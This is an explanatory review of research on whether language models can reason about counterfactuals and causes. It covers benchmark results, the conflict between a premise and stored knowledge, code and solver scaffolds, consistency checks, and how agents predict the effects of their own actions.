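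*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* similarly reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on causal problems generalises to CLadder and three other tests. Such transfer is encouraging but doesn't prove that a model has learned to reason about causes, because different tests can share the same shortcuts. After Clarke and colleagues trained four open models on 4,000 CLadder questions and answers, the models' accuracy on CounterBench rose from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. The random forest, which has no causal model, scored higher than all four. Hidden values in programs are a stronger test, because a model usually can't get all the answers from surface features, and an evaluator can change the program's structure after training.

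## What happens when the premise contradicts what the model knows?

A surgeon sees a fracture in a patient's left femur and schedules an operation. What would have happened if he had recommended physiotherapy instead? On Pearl's account, the bone would still have been broken, because the fracture came before the recommendation, and the surgeon's colleagues would probably have objected. But in most texts where a surgeon recommends physiotherapy, no bone is broken. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rewrite this scene, and it wrote that the bone was intact and the soft tissue was inflamed.

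To answer a what-if question, a model has to override one fact and keep everything that the change doesn't affect. But training on text biases the model toward whatever usually appears with the new premise. The programs with a hidden number r mostly avoid this problem, because no model has learned from its training data what r should be.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

The number-base test that Vashishtha and colleagues criticised comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023). They changed a rule in each of 11 tasks and compared four models' scores under the usual and changed rules. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when it reasoned step by step.

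| Task | What changed | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% |
| Work out what a Python program returns | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% |
| Judge whether four opening chess moves are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows from premises | The premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |

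Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had lost almost all its ability there. The researchers also asked an easier question about each changed rule to check whether GPT-4 had missed the instruction. It named the new starting squares of the knights and bishops correctly every time, and gave the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time. So it had mostly understood the new rules but failed to apply them throughout a longer task.

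GPT-4 also did better in base 16 (74%) than in base 9, although base 9 is closer to base 10. Base 16 is common in computing, so the gap seems to reflect how often each base appeared in the training text. Wu and colleagues suppose that people could adapt to such changes given enough time, but they didn't test any people. The figures are dated, since all four models are from 2023 or earlier.

### A false premise and a stored fact

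Wu and colleagues put the new rule in the prompt, and the rest of the task needed little factual knowledge. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) studies questions that combine a premise in the prompt with a fact from training. For example, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in if Paris were in Italy? To answer "Italy", a model has to ignore the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

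In their main test, they told a model to assume that one event causes another, then asked it a yes-or-no question about causes. They used four kinds of premise. The last column gives the approximate accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking without extra training.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known link | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
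| Adds a link | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts a known link | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it help cacti grow? | About 50%, as for guessing |
| Has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with written reasoning. Accuracy rose to about 90% for added links but improved only marginally for contradictory ones. GPT-5 Thinking reasons before it answers, so its low score is hard to attribute to too few passes.

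Some of the errors probably occur because the contradictory questions are hard to interpret, though. The prompt doesn't specify whether rain keeps its ordinary effects. If rain expands deserts but still soaks the ground, it isn't obvious whether cacti benefit, and a careful person might hesitate too. The instruction to "feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context" makes this worse because it lets the model use knowledge that the premise is supposed to replace.

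In its survey of earlier work, *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) also attributes the drop in performance on such tasks mainly to the conflict between the model's stored knowledge and the premise. It adds that larger models often rely on stored knowledge over the premise, though this depends on how coherent and reliable the conflicting text appears.

### Rewriting a scene

In a story, readers can see exactly which facts a model keeps. *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* (2021) noted that a language model can easily write a fluent ending for a changed story if it is free to alter a lot. The difficult part is altering only what the change affects.

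Raghavan and colleagues built CoBe, a benchmark of 2,377 short scenes, to test this. They explain the distinction with an old example from philosophy. Suppose that Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy and acted alone. "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is reasonable. This is association, in which we keep the fact that Kennedy died and look for another explanation. "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is false. This is a counterfactual, in which we remove Oswald's shot but keep the fact that he acted alone, so nobody else shoots and Kennedy survives that day.

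For each scene, the benchmark lists what should change and what should not. Claude Opus 4.7 judges each rewrite, which fails if it breaks any of these criteria. GPT-5.4 Pro passed 55.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 itself 52.4%, an average of 53.94%. The much smaller Gemma 27B passed 48.5%. Models failed most often by changing events that the proposed change could not have affected, and less often by omitting consequences of that change.

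Some of these failures are plain mistakes. In one scene, a professor has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the drive to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked what would have happened had he played music, Gemini 3.1 Pro described a clear sky and a brilliant view, though nothing suggests that his music affects the weather.

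Other failures are more debatable. In another scene, a high carbon content makes steel brittle, and the alloy breaks during forging. When asked to rewrite the text as if the alloy had not fractured, Claude Opus 4.7 lowered the carbon content. In the expected answer, the steel is still brittle but somehow survives. This answer is correct on Pearl's reading, in which an outside intervention prevents the fracture. On the backtracking reading, however, the alloy held because something earlier was different, so Claude's version is the natural one. The femur answer can be defended in the same way, since a surgeon who recommends physiotherapy has presumably not seen a fracture.

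Raghavan and colleagues reply that they phrased each request in three ways, such as "what would have happened instead had…", and the scores hardly differed. They conclude that the models lack the ability and did not misread the request. But none of the three phrasings includes an instruction to leave earlier events unchanged, so a model that backtracks on one would probably backtrack on all of them. The human raters who checked the judge did receive this instruction, along with a worked example of a rewrite that violates it.

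The judge is also stricter than human raters. Three experts rated 100 rewrites from one model, and all three agreed on only 65. The judge matched the majority on 77. In 21 of the 23 disagreements, it rejected a rewrite that the majority had accepted. These figures and the reported precision imply that the majority accepted 67 rewrites and the judge only 48. The researchers attribute the gap partly to specialist knowledge and grammar that the raters lacked. Even so, a score near 54% probably understates how often people would find the rewrites acceptable. No people wrote rewrites, so there is no human score to compare with the models'.

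### Findings that go against intuition

The premise can also conflict with a general expectation. In 1998, some Israeli daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and lateness went up. Most people would expect the opposite. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) collected 40 published findings about policies and labelled each as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. Four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) answered a question about each case ten times with each of five prompts, for 8,000 trials in total.

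In 26 of the cases, the question was whether some outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. Eight of these cases were counter-intuitive. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Prompt | All 26 cases | The 8 counter-intuitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 72% | 70% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53% | 65% |
| Think step by step | 93% | 84% |
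| Fill in a template of mechanisms, confounders and prediction | 94% | 85% |
| Some analysts say that the policy had no effect | 34% | 42% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 13.8 percentage points on the counter-intuitive cases, compared with 26.7 on the obvious ones. According to the study, this is because written reasoning starts from the same intuition as a quick answer and only partly overcomes it. Taking a majority vote over the ten repetitions raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%. The models tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so sampling more responses would not correct it.

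Intuition doesn't seem to be the main problem, though, because the obvious cases weren't much easier than the counter-intuitive ones before any reasoning. Accuracy on the obvious cases rose by 26.7 points, so it started at 73.3% at most, close to the 70% for the counter-intuitive ones. Averaged over all five prompts, accuracy was 68.2% on the obvious cases and 69% on the counter-intuitive ones.

Many of the errors may have occurred because the question asks what would have happened without a policy. California introduced a tobacco-control programme in 1988, and the correct answer is that smoking would have increased without it. A model that answers "decrease" may know that the programme reduced smoking, but have reported the effect of the policy instead of the effect of its absence. The prompt also doesn't specify a comparison, so "decrease" is defensible if smoking would have kept falling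 without the programme, only more slowly. Where the right answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". This fits models reporting the effect of the policy instead of its absence, but it also fits a false belief about the policy, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

Even the daycare case, where accuracy was just 39%, is ambiguous in this way. The correct answer is that lateness would have decreased without the fine. The wrong answer, "increase", could come either from following intuition or from repeating the study's finding that the fine increased lateness.

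Accuracy did not depend on how often other researchers had cited a finding. The study treats this as evidence against the claim that models are causal parrots, and concludes that they have the knowledge but fail to reason with it. The lack of a correlation across 40 cases is weak support for that conclusion, especially since all of them were chosen for being prominent enough to be in the training data. A model that remembers a finding can also answer by reversing its direction, without abduction or any other reasoning about a particular case.

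The remaining 14 cases had yes-or-no questions, and the models got 98.7% of them right. The correct answer to every one was "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would do just as well.

Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine also predicted the results of all 40 cases. They scored 65%, 63% and 63%, below the models' average of 79.6%. Three people is a very small sample, and the models' training data probably covered many of the studies, so the comparison is weak evidence of who reasons better. It does show that the cases are hard for educated people. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 94.5% on the eight counter-intuitive cases and 94.3% on all 26, so it had no special difficulty with surprising findings.

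### Ability, memory or instructions

Wu and colleagues found that putting worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy at base-9 addition from 39% with none to 80% with four and 88% with 16. In base 8, a single example raised it from 60% to 97%. A few examples should not help this much if the model lacked the ability altogether. GPT-4 could evidently carry out most of these additions, but did not do so reliably when given only the instruction.

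Yamin and colleagues tested more directly what a network can learn, by training small transformers from scratch on an invented set of facts and then fine-tuning them on questions with a false premise. The premise could concern the first of two facts needed for the answer, the second, or neither. The networks soon learned to repeat the name mentioned in the premise, and never did well when the premise was irrelevant. Fine-tuning worked perfectly on another new task, writing out the steps between two known facts, so the problem was specific to false premises. When the researchers instead mixed false-premise questions into the original training, accuracy on even the worst of the three types approached 100%.

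So a transformer can learn to override one fact and keep the others, at least with single-word facts and two-step questions. When and how it learns this matters. The small networks relied too much on the premise, while the commercial models relied too much on facts they had already learned. Yamin and colleagues suspect that developers' later training for factual accuracy causes the difference, but they didn't test this.

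Reliance on memory is therefore the best-supported explanation for the arithmetic results, and it probably contributes to the others. For CoBe and the policy cases, unclear instructions are a serious alternative explanation. Researchers could test this on CoBe by adding a sentence to each request saying that everything before the change, and everything it doesn't affect, stays as it was. If the scores rise sharply, the models had mostly been answering a different question because the instructions were unclear. Unclear instructions would not explain the broken femur case if Claude still mends the bone in its answer.

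## What do code, solvers and checkers add?

A code interpreter would not have stopped Claude from treating the broken femur as intact, because the mistake was in deciding which facts stay the same. Code is more useful for problems like the programs with a hidden number, where models often had a workable method but made errors during a long simulation. A scaffold can pass such calculations to an ordinary program. Running the program adds no new facts about the world, so any improvement comes from extra computation or exact calculation.

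### Dividing the work between model and program

One way to divide the work on a counterfactual question is as follows:

1. The language model turns the question into variables and equations, and lists the facts that the question reports.
2. A program carries out Pearl's abduction, intervention and prediction, running the changed equations once for each set of hidden values that fits those facts.
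3. The language model turns the results into an answer.

The program does the arithmetic correctly and tries every candidate, so in the remainder example it would find all three values of r that fit. If there are too many candidates to try one by one, it can call a solver, software that searches efficiently for values that satisfy a set of conditions.

But the program runs whatever equations the language model wrote. *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model misreading a question from CLadder. In the question's invented world, people drink coffee if they live near a college or a background factor is active. They earn a high salary if the background factor is active or they drink coffee. GPT-4o treated the "or" in the salary rule as "and".

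Suppose GPT-4o had written this mistake into a program. Someone lives far from any college and earns a high salary. Would the salary still have been high without coffee?

| | With "or" (correct) | With "and" (misread) |
|---|---|---|
| Background factor that fits the facts | Active | Active |
| Coffee after the change | No | No |
| Salary | High | Low |

Both versions fit the facts, so the program finishes normally with either one and its output doesn't reveal the error. If the person had instead lived near a college and had a high salary while the background factor was inactive, no values would have satisfied the "and" version, and a solver would have reported that. So a solver can catch a wrong equation only if the equation contradicts something in the question.

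### From documents to counterfactuals

Gendron and colleagues came across the coffee error while testing a system that answers what-if questions about documents. A language model reads a text and returns a causal graph, with a value for each variable and a guess at any hidden factors. If there are several texts, the system merges their graphs. To answer a question, it estimates the hidden factors, sets the changed variable to its new value, and predicts each affected variable from its direct causes. All other variables keep their values. If the graph is right, this prevents the kind of mistake Claude made with the femur.

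The language model, not a program, estimates the hidden values and predicts the outcomes. On CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, GPT-4o scored 52% in this system, about the same as guessing, and 61% when the researchers supplied the correct graph. GPT-3.5 did no better with the correct graph than with its own. The older GPT-4 scored 60% with only an ordinary prompt.

Gendron and colleagues conclude that prediction is the bottleneck, since most of the models built nearly correct graphs. But the system's design may have contributed. The model predicts each variable from its direct causes, without access to the whole text. The graph's arrows show that coffee and the background factor both affect salary, but not whether one of them is enough, so the word "or" may have been missing when the model made its prediction. Equations would have preserved the "or", and a program could then have computed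 the prediction exactly.

The researchers also tried the system on news about oil prices. One article described Malaysia's economy early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the country's main share index stood at 1,280.63. The researchers asked what would have happened if the pandemic had been mild and the government had not changed. GPT-4o put the index at 1,580 and Llama 3.1 at 1,500. The two models made opposite guesses about the hidden factor, whether the pandemic might soon end, yet both predicted a healthier economy. These figures can't be checked against a true answer, and the researchers offer the case only as an illustration.

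### Code on supplied data

Many causal questions come with a table of data instead of equations. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) tested how well models avoid common statistical traps in such data. In Simpson's paradox, for example, patients who take a treatment may recover more often than untreated patients overall but less often within every age group. The researchers generated 75 datasets of more than 500 rows each, so they knew the true effects. Ten models answered questions about the data, once by reading the rows directly and once by writing code and interpreting its output. GPT-4o then graded the answers against a list of requirements.

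The table gives scores as percentages of the maximum, first without code and then with it.

| | All questions | Confounding and selection bias | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41 → 43 | 41 → 62 | 19 → 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25 → 37 | 17 → 47 | 7 → 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24 → 32 | 20 → 37 | 13 → 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 → 20 | 18 → 24 | 10 → 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 → 8 | 17 → 5 | 6 → 1 |

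Code helped the stronger models most with confounding, probably because spotting Simpson's paradox requires counting recoveries within each group, which is trivial in code but very hard to do by reading hundreds of rows. Weaker models often wrote code that failed to run, and one chance to debug it could at best bring their scores back to what they had been without code. With code, o4-mini got worse in three of the six categories, although a figure caption in the paper reports substantial gains on every task.

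Every model scored below 19% on the counterfactual questions, with or without code. This may be because such questions often can't be answered from data alone, as in the two worlds with identical trial results, and calculation can't change that. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

Du and colleagues also showed that a name can override the data. They gave three models data on a drink's health effects, calling the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time, whatever its name or the data.

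### Choosing what to calculate

To estimate an effect from data, you first have to choose a comparison that would reveal it. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores this choice separately from the calculation. The paper tested GPT-5.3, with a Python interpreter, on 174 questions from 73 published studies and three textbooks. The model named the right type of study for 81% of the questions and the right outcome variable for 96%, but its full specification of the study was correct for only 38%. Even so, 83% of its estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval of the reference answer.

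The 38% score understates how well GPT-5.3 did. In 28 cases, it gave the wrong technical label to the quantity it was estimating. If those answers had no other faults, ignoring the label would raise the score to 54%. Another 24 errors came from repeatedly mistaking data from one textbook example for a randomised trial. The 42 answers that left out necessary control variables are more serious, because an uncontrolled confounder can bias the estimate even if the code computes it correctly.

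Some errors come from overlooking a better comparison. One of the original studies examined whether growing up with a larger share of sisters affects men's views on gender roles. Families with many daughters may differ from others in ways that also affect those views. The study therefore used the sex of each man's next-younger sibling, which is roughly random, as an *instrument*, something that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. GPT-5.3 identified the cause and the outcome but tried to adjust for differences between the men instead of using the instrument.

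Asking models for code doesn't seem to improve their choice of method. *CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared four ways of prompting models on more than 300 questions. On data from real studies, GPT-5 mini scored 61% for its choice of method with a direct prompt, 54% with step-by-step reasoning, 50% when it wrote its reasoning as a program, and 52% when it alternated between reasoning and using tools. These figures measure only the choice of method, so they don't show that code made the estimates less accurate. In a further comparison, the four OpenAI models chose the right outcome variable more than 90% of the time but the right control variables only about half the time.

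*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve newer agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. For each task, a program generated a causal model and data, and a language model wrote a matching story, so no agent could have seen the answers in training. The agents could analyze the data however they liked, but couldn't collect more or access the internet. All recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, and tool failures were the rarest type of error. The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data could answer a question when it couldn't, usually because the agent relied on an instrumental variable.

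In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and a researcher wants the average effect of irrigation on soil erosion. Farmers irrigate only if the subsidy is large enough and their soil is permeable. Nobody has measured the soil, which also affects erosion directly. The subsidy can serve as an instrument, but only for fields with permeable soil. The other fields are never irrigated, so the data don't show what irrigation would do to them. The average effect over all fields therefore can't be determined unless one assumes that irrigation affects both kinds of field equally. An agent can still run the standard instrument formula and get a precise-looking number.

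On the benchmark's more realistic exam, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 96% of the tasks graded only as right or wrong, and Gemma 4 26B answered 59%. A solver could probably narrow this gap. Given a causal graph, existing algorithms can decide whether an effect is identifiable, and Leban and colleagues used such software to produce their answer key. Since every agent extracted the graph correctly, a scaffold that passed it to the same software should remove many of the false claims. This would be harder in real research, where there is no story that states the graph.

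Astra also used the fewest tokens on that exam, about 5,000 per task. The seventh-ranked agent used 456,000, much of it to probe the data over many calls. Token use had no steady relationship with score on these exams. The agents' estimates of uncertainty were poor throughout. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, mostly because intervals centred on the right value were too narrow.

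### Who checks the answer?

Many models solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. On the harder exam from Leban and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B solved 75% of the right-or-wrong tasks at least once in three runs, but only 32% in all three. A checker that could recognise the correct runs would therefore be very useful.

The simplest checker is the model itself. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their own reasoning without outside feedback and found that accuracy often fell. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues also found that a debate between copies of a model did no better than a majority vote over the same number of answers.

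Gendron and colleagues later found another example of unreliable self-assessment when they asked models to rate the causal graphs and predictions their system had produced. GPT-4 gave its predictions an average confidence of about 0.9 out of 1, although its accuracy in the system was no better than guessing.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed leaving verification to other software. The language model suggests a plan, an external verifier tests it against a formal description of the task, and the model tries again using the verifier's criticisms. If the verifier is sound, any plan it accepts is correct according to that description.

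For causal questions, the formal description is the causal model. If the language model wrote the causal model, an external verifier can confirm that the answer follows from the equations, but not that the equations match the question. For example, the coffee program with "and" in place of "or" would pass this check.

Data can provide an independent check on some assumptions. *Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent that chooses a statistical method, runs diagnostic tests on the data and can switch methods before it estimates the effect. Such tests can show whether the irrigation subsidy really changes how many farmers irrigate. They generally can't rule out other ways the subsidy might affect erosion, such as by paying for new drainage, because that requires knowledge of how the farms work.

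### Changing the premise and changing it back

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check called *double counterfactual consistency*, which needs neither known correct answers nor outside software. The model answers a question, changes a premise and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. Undoing the change should restore the original question, so the first and third answers should match.

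In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog, and the remaining 25 are OLED. The model then recalculates with a promotion that sells five more smart TVs but leaves the total at 40, and gets 20 OLED sets. When it removes the promotion, it gets 25 again, so the response passes because the first and third answers match. If they differ, the scaffold discards the response and samples another. On average, it took 3.97 attempts to get a match.

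The researchers tested this method on six small open models. The method substantially improved most results on school mathematics problems with an added condition or irrelevant information. The Qwen models were an exception on problems with irrelevant information, because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their usual reasoning, but they improved once the researchers removed the examples. On questions about altered Python programs, the method helped the Llama models and made the others worse. It did little or nothing for the original school problems.

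Some of the gains may come from extra attempts. The study compares the method with a single answer per question, with and without worked examples in the prompt, but not with a majority vote over four ordinary answers, which would use a similar amount of computation. That comparison matters because of what Huang and colleagues found about debate.

A match also doesn't prove that an answer is correct. Write T = 0 for the original premise, T = 1 for the changed one, Ŷ for the model's answer and Ŷ′ for its answer after undoing the change. The check passes if

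Ŷ(T = 0) = Ŷ′(T = 0).

This condition doesn't include the answer to the what-if question, Ŷ(T = 1). Lin and colleagues argue that the third answer depends on the second being right, but a model can get the third by solving the original problem again.

In one of the researchers' examples, a model passes a consistency check with a wrong answer. Randolph is 55 and will reveal his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney; otherwise, the model should give his age as 0. He is only five years older, so the correct answer is 0. A small Llama model answered 55, then "cannot be determined", then 55 again, and passed because its first and third answers matched. The researchers had trained it to produce matching answers, deliberately for longer than they recommend, and it had apparently learned to repeat its first answer. It could copy that answer because it wrote all three in one response.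 Separate calls would prevent copying, but they cost more.

The check can also reject correct answers. In another example, Phi-4 correctly worked out that a tube held 14 bouncy balls. It then changed the total number of toys, but when it tried to undo this change, it also altered the number of stuffed animals and got 16. The scaffold would then discard the correct answer.

How much a consistency check helps depends on the kind of mistake the model makes. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. If its errors are random slips that rarely produce the same wrong answer twice, almost every answer that passes the check will be correct. If it always misreads the other 40% in the same way, all its answers will pass and accuracy will stay at 60%. Reading "or" as "and" could easily be a repeated mistake of this kind.

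### Whose reasoning is it?

Researchers disagree about whether the language model or the program did the reasoning when the two together answer a what-if question correctly. Gendron and colleagues credit language models with causal inference only "as a part of a larger framework". Kambhampati and colleagues treat the model mainly as a source of suggestions and rely on the verifiers for any guarantee that a plan works. Sawarni and colleagues, by contrast, consider the design of a causal study its core intellectual work and the calculation largely technical. On that view, a model that designs the study correctly has done the hard part, even if it leaves the calculation to Python.

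Acharya and colleagues are right that the finished answer needs both parts, but how much credit each deserves depends on how much the question states. The coffee question gives every rule, so the model only has to write the rules as code. The program then finds the hidden factor and works out what would have happened, so it would be misleading to credit the model with the abduction. In the study of sisters, the data contain no rule for choosing a fair comparison. Someone has to realise that a younger sibling's sex is close to random, and a model that did so would be reasoning about causes even if it never calculated anything.

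The distinction may not matter much to a user who always has the whole system, but it matters for predicting what happens when part of the system is missing. A model that does well on the coffee question with a solver may fail without one. It may also fail with the solver on a question that doesn't state the rules.

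## Can a model predict the results of its own actions?

A solver can run equations it is given, but people who ask a system to act for them rarely give it any. An agent told to buy a disk online has to work out what each click would do. To choose well, it needs P(outcome | do(action)), the chance of an outcome if the agent itself takes the action. A model trained on records of other people's behaviour learns P(outcome | action), the chance of that outcome when one of those people chose the action. The two differ if those people knew something relevant that the records leave out, as with the doctors who mostly gave the drug to patients it helped.

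### Mistaking a choice for evidence

Suppose a machine is in state A or state B with equal probability, and it starts only if someone presses the matching button. An expert who knows the state presses the right button 90% of the time. The records include which button the expert pressed and whether the machine started, but not the state. In these records, 90% of presses of button A start the machine.

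Now a model that has learned from the records has to operate the machine without knowing the state. The expert pressed each button half of the time, so a model that imitates the expert picks one at random. Say it picks A. The probability of state A is still 50%, because a random pick has no connection with the state. But if the model treats its own press as it would treat the expert's, it calculates

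P(state A | A pressed) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If the machine is slow to respond, the model may press again before it sees a result. It now expects an expert to press A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so it will probably repeat its choice. A second press of A raises its estimate to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 98.8%, although it has learned nothing about the machine.

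*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "self-delusion" for a model's mistake of treating its own actions as if someone who knew the facts had chosen them. In one example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and an expert always opens the box with the prize. A model that imitates the expert opens a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. In a second, hypothetical example, a restaurant chatbot wrongly announces cheeseburgers. It agrees when a customer corrects it to tacos, but goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. Its earlier announcement is still in its input and reads as if someone who knew the menu wrote it.

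Their remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions. Write θ for the hidden state, a for the action and o for what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating, each up to a constant factor, are:

- action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen this action in that state. The model then learns from the result of its press but doesn't treat the press itself as evidence about θ.

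A simulation with five slot machines shows the effect this term can have. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert picked the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the imitating model treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up choosing mostly the best machine in all three.

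Three runs are weak evidence on their own, but the arithmetic explains the pattern. A play without a payout should cut the odds that a machine is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But if the model mistakes its own choice for an expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six, so even a failed play doubles them.

Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching* to train a model to make the right kind of update. The model acts, and its action is added to the history. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and training raises the probability the model gives to the expert's choice. Because the model chose the actions in the history without knowing the state, it learns that those actions carry no information about the state.

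This requires an expert who is available during training. A fixed set of recordings is generally not enough, because once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

Self-delusion does not occur if no hidden factor influences both the expert's actions and what the model observes. For example, if the button records included the state and the model could see it, a press would give it no further information about the state. The problem is also negligible if observations reveal the hidden factor quickly. After one failed start, even a model that was 90% sure of state A can conclude that the machine is in state B. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) describes the cases in between. The delusion is small when most of the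 evidence about the hidden factor comes from how the environment responds, and large when most of it comes from the expert's choices, as when the expert is consistent and the environment is erratic.

According to *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), a model can first learn the structure of a task from recordings, then lose the self-delusion with a little further training on the correct distribution. Chatbot developers also train models on the models' own outputs, which probably has a similar effect. It is unclear how much self-delusion remains in current chatbots.

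### Trying out actions in simulation

Some scaffolds have the model predict the results of several actions before it takes one. This look-ahead works as follows:

1. The model proposes a few possible actions.
2. It predicts the result of each, so it serves as a simulator.
3. It scores the predicted results.
4. The scaffold either carries out the best action or continues the simulation from the predicted results.

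An early version never touched a real environment. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used one language model both to propose actions and to predict their results. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the model predicted how each move would change the stacks. The scaffold built a tree of possible moves and chose which branch to explore next by the largest value of

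Q + w √(ln N / n).

Here Q is the estimated future reward of a move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of times the search has tried this move from there, and w is a fixed weight. The second term favours moves the search has rarely tried. After each simulated sequence, the scaffold updated Q for every move in it.

With this search, LLaMA-33B solved 64% of problems that needed two, four or six moves, while the same model with an ordinary chain of thought failed almost completely. The model received no new facts about the blocks, so any improvement had to come from computation. But the scaffold also supplied the legal moves and rewarded positions that met more of the goal's conditions, so the comparison doesn't show how much simulating the moves contributed.

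Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, applied look-ahead to websites, where an agent often can't undo an action such as submitting an order. For each possible click or text entry, GPT-4o described how the page would change. It then scored the predicted result as completing the task (1), on track (0.5) or off track (0). The scaffold averaged several scores for each action, carried out the best action on the real site and repeated the process from the new page.

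The table gives the percentage of tasks completed for each model used to predict page changes. A reactive agent chooses its next action without simulating anything.

| Simulator | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reactive agent) | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

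The last two tests had only about 100 tasks each, so the 4.8-point gain on Mind2Web-Live is a difference of five tasks. An agent that explored by clicking on the real pages and backtracking did slightly better on VisualWebArena, at 26.2%, but took four to five times as long. It also had to reset the site to undo its actions, which is impossible on most real websites.

Dreamer-7B is a version of Qwen2-VL-7B that the researchers trained on 3.1 million web interactions. A program generated these by clicking, typing and selecting largely at random, favoring common actions and newly revealed buttons. This is a good way to learn P(outcome | do(action)), although the paper doesn't describe it that way. The program's choices depended on what was on the page, not on private knowledge of the site, so they couldn't mislead the model as the expert's presses did.

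### How accurate are the simulators?

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as simulators of text environments. After each action, the model had to predict the environment's next message exactly. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), a text adventure (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop).

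| | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65 | 57 | 18 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77 | 73 | 49 | 57 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67 | 49 | 44 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on each environment | 99.9 | 99 | 71 | 79 |

Exact matching exaggerates the advantage of training, because a trained model learns the environment's phrasing as well as its rules, while a prompted model can predict the right result in different words and be marked wrong. The researchers acknowledge that exact matching understates accuracy in TextWorld, where several descriptions can fit the same situation.

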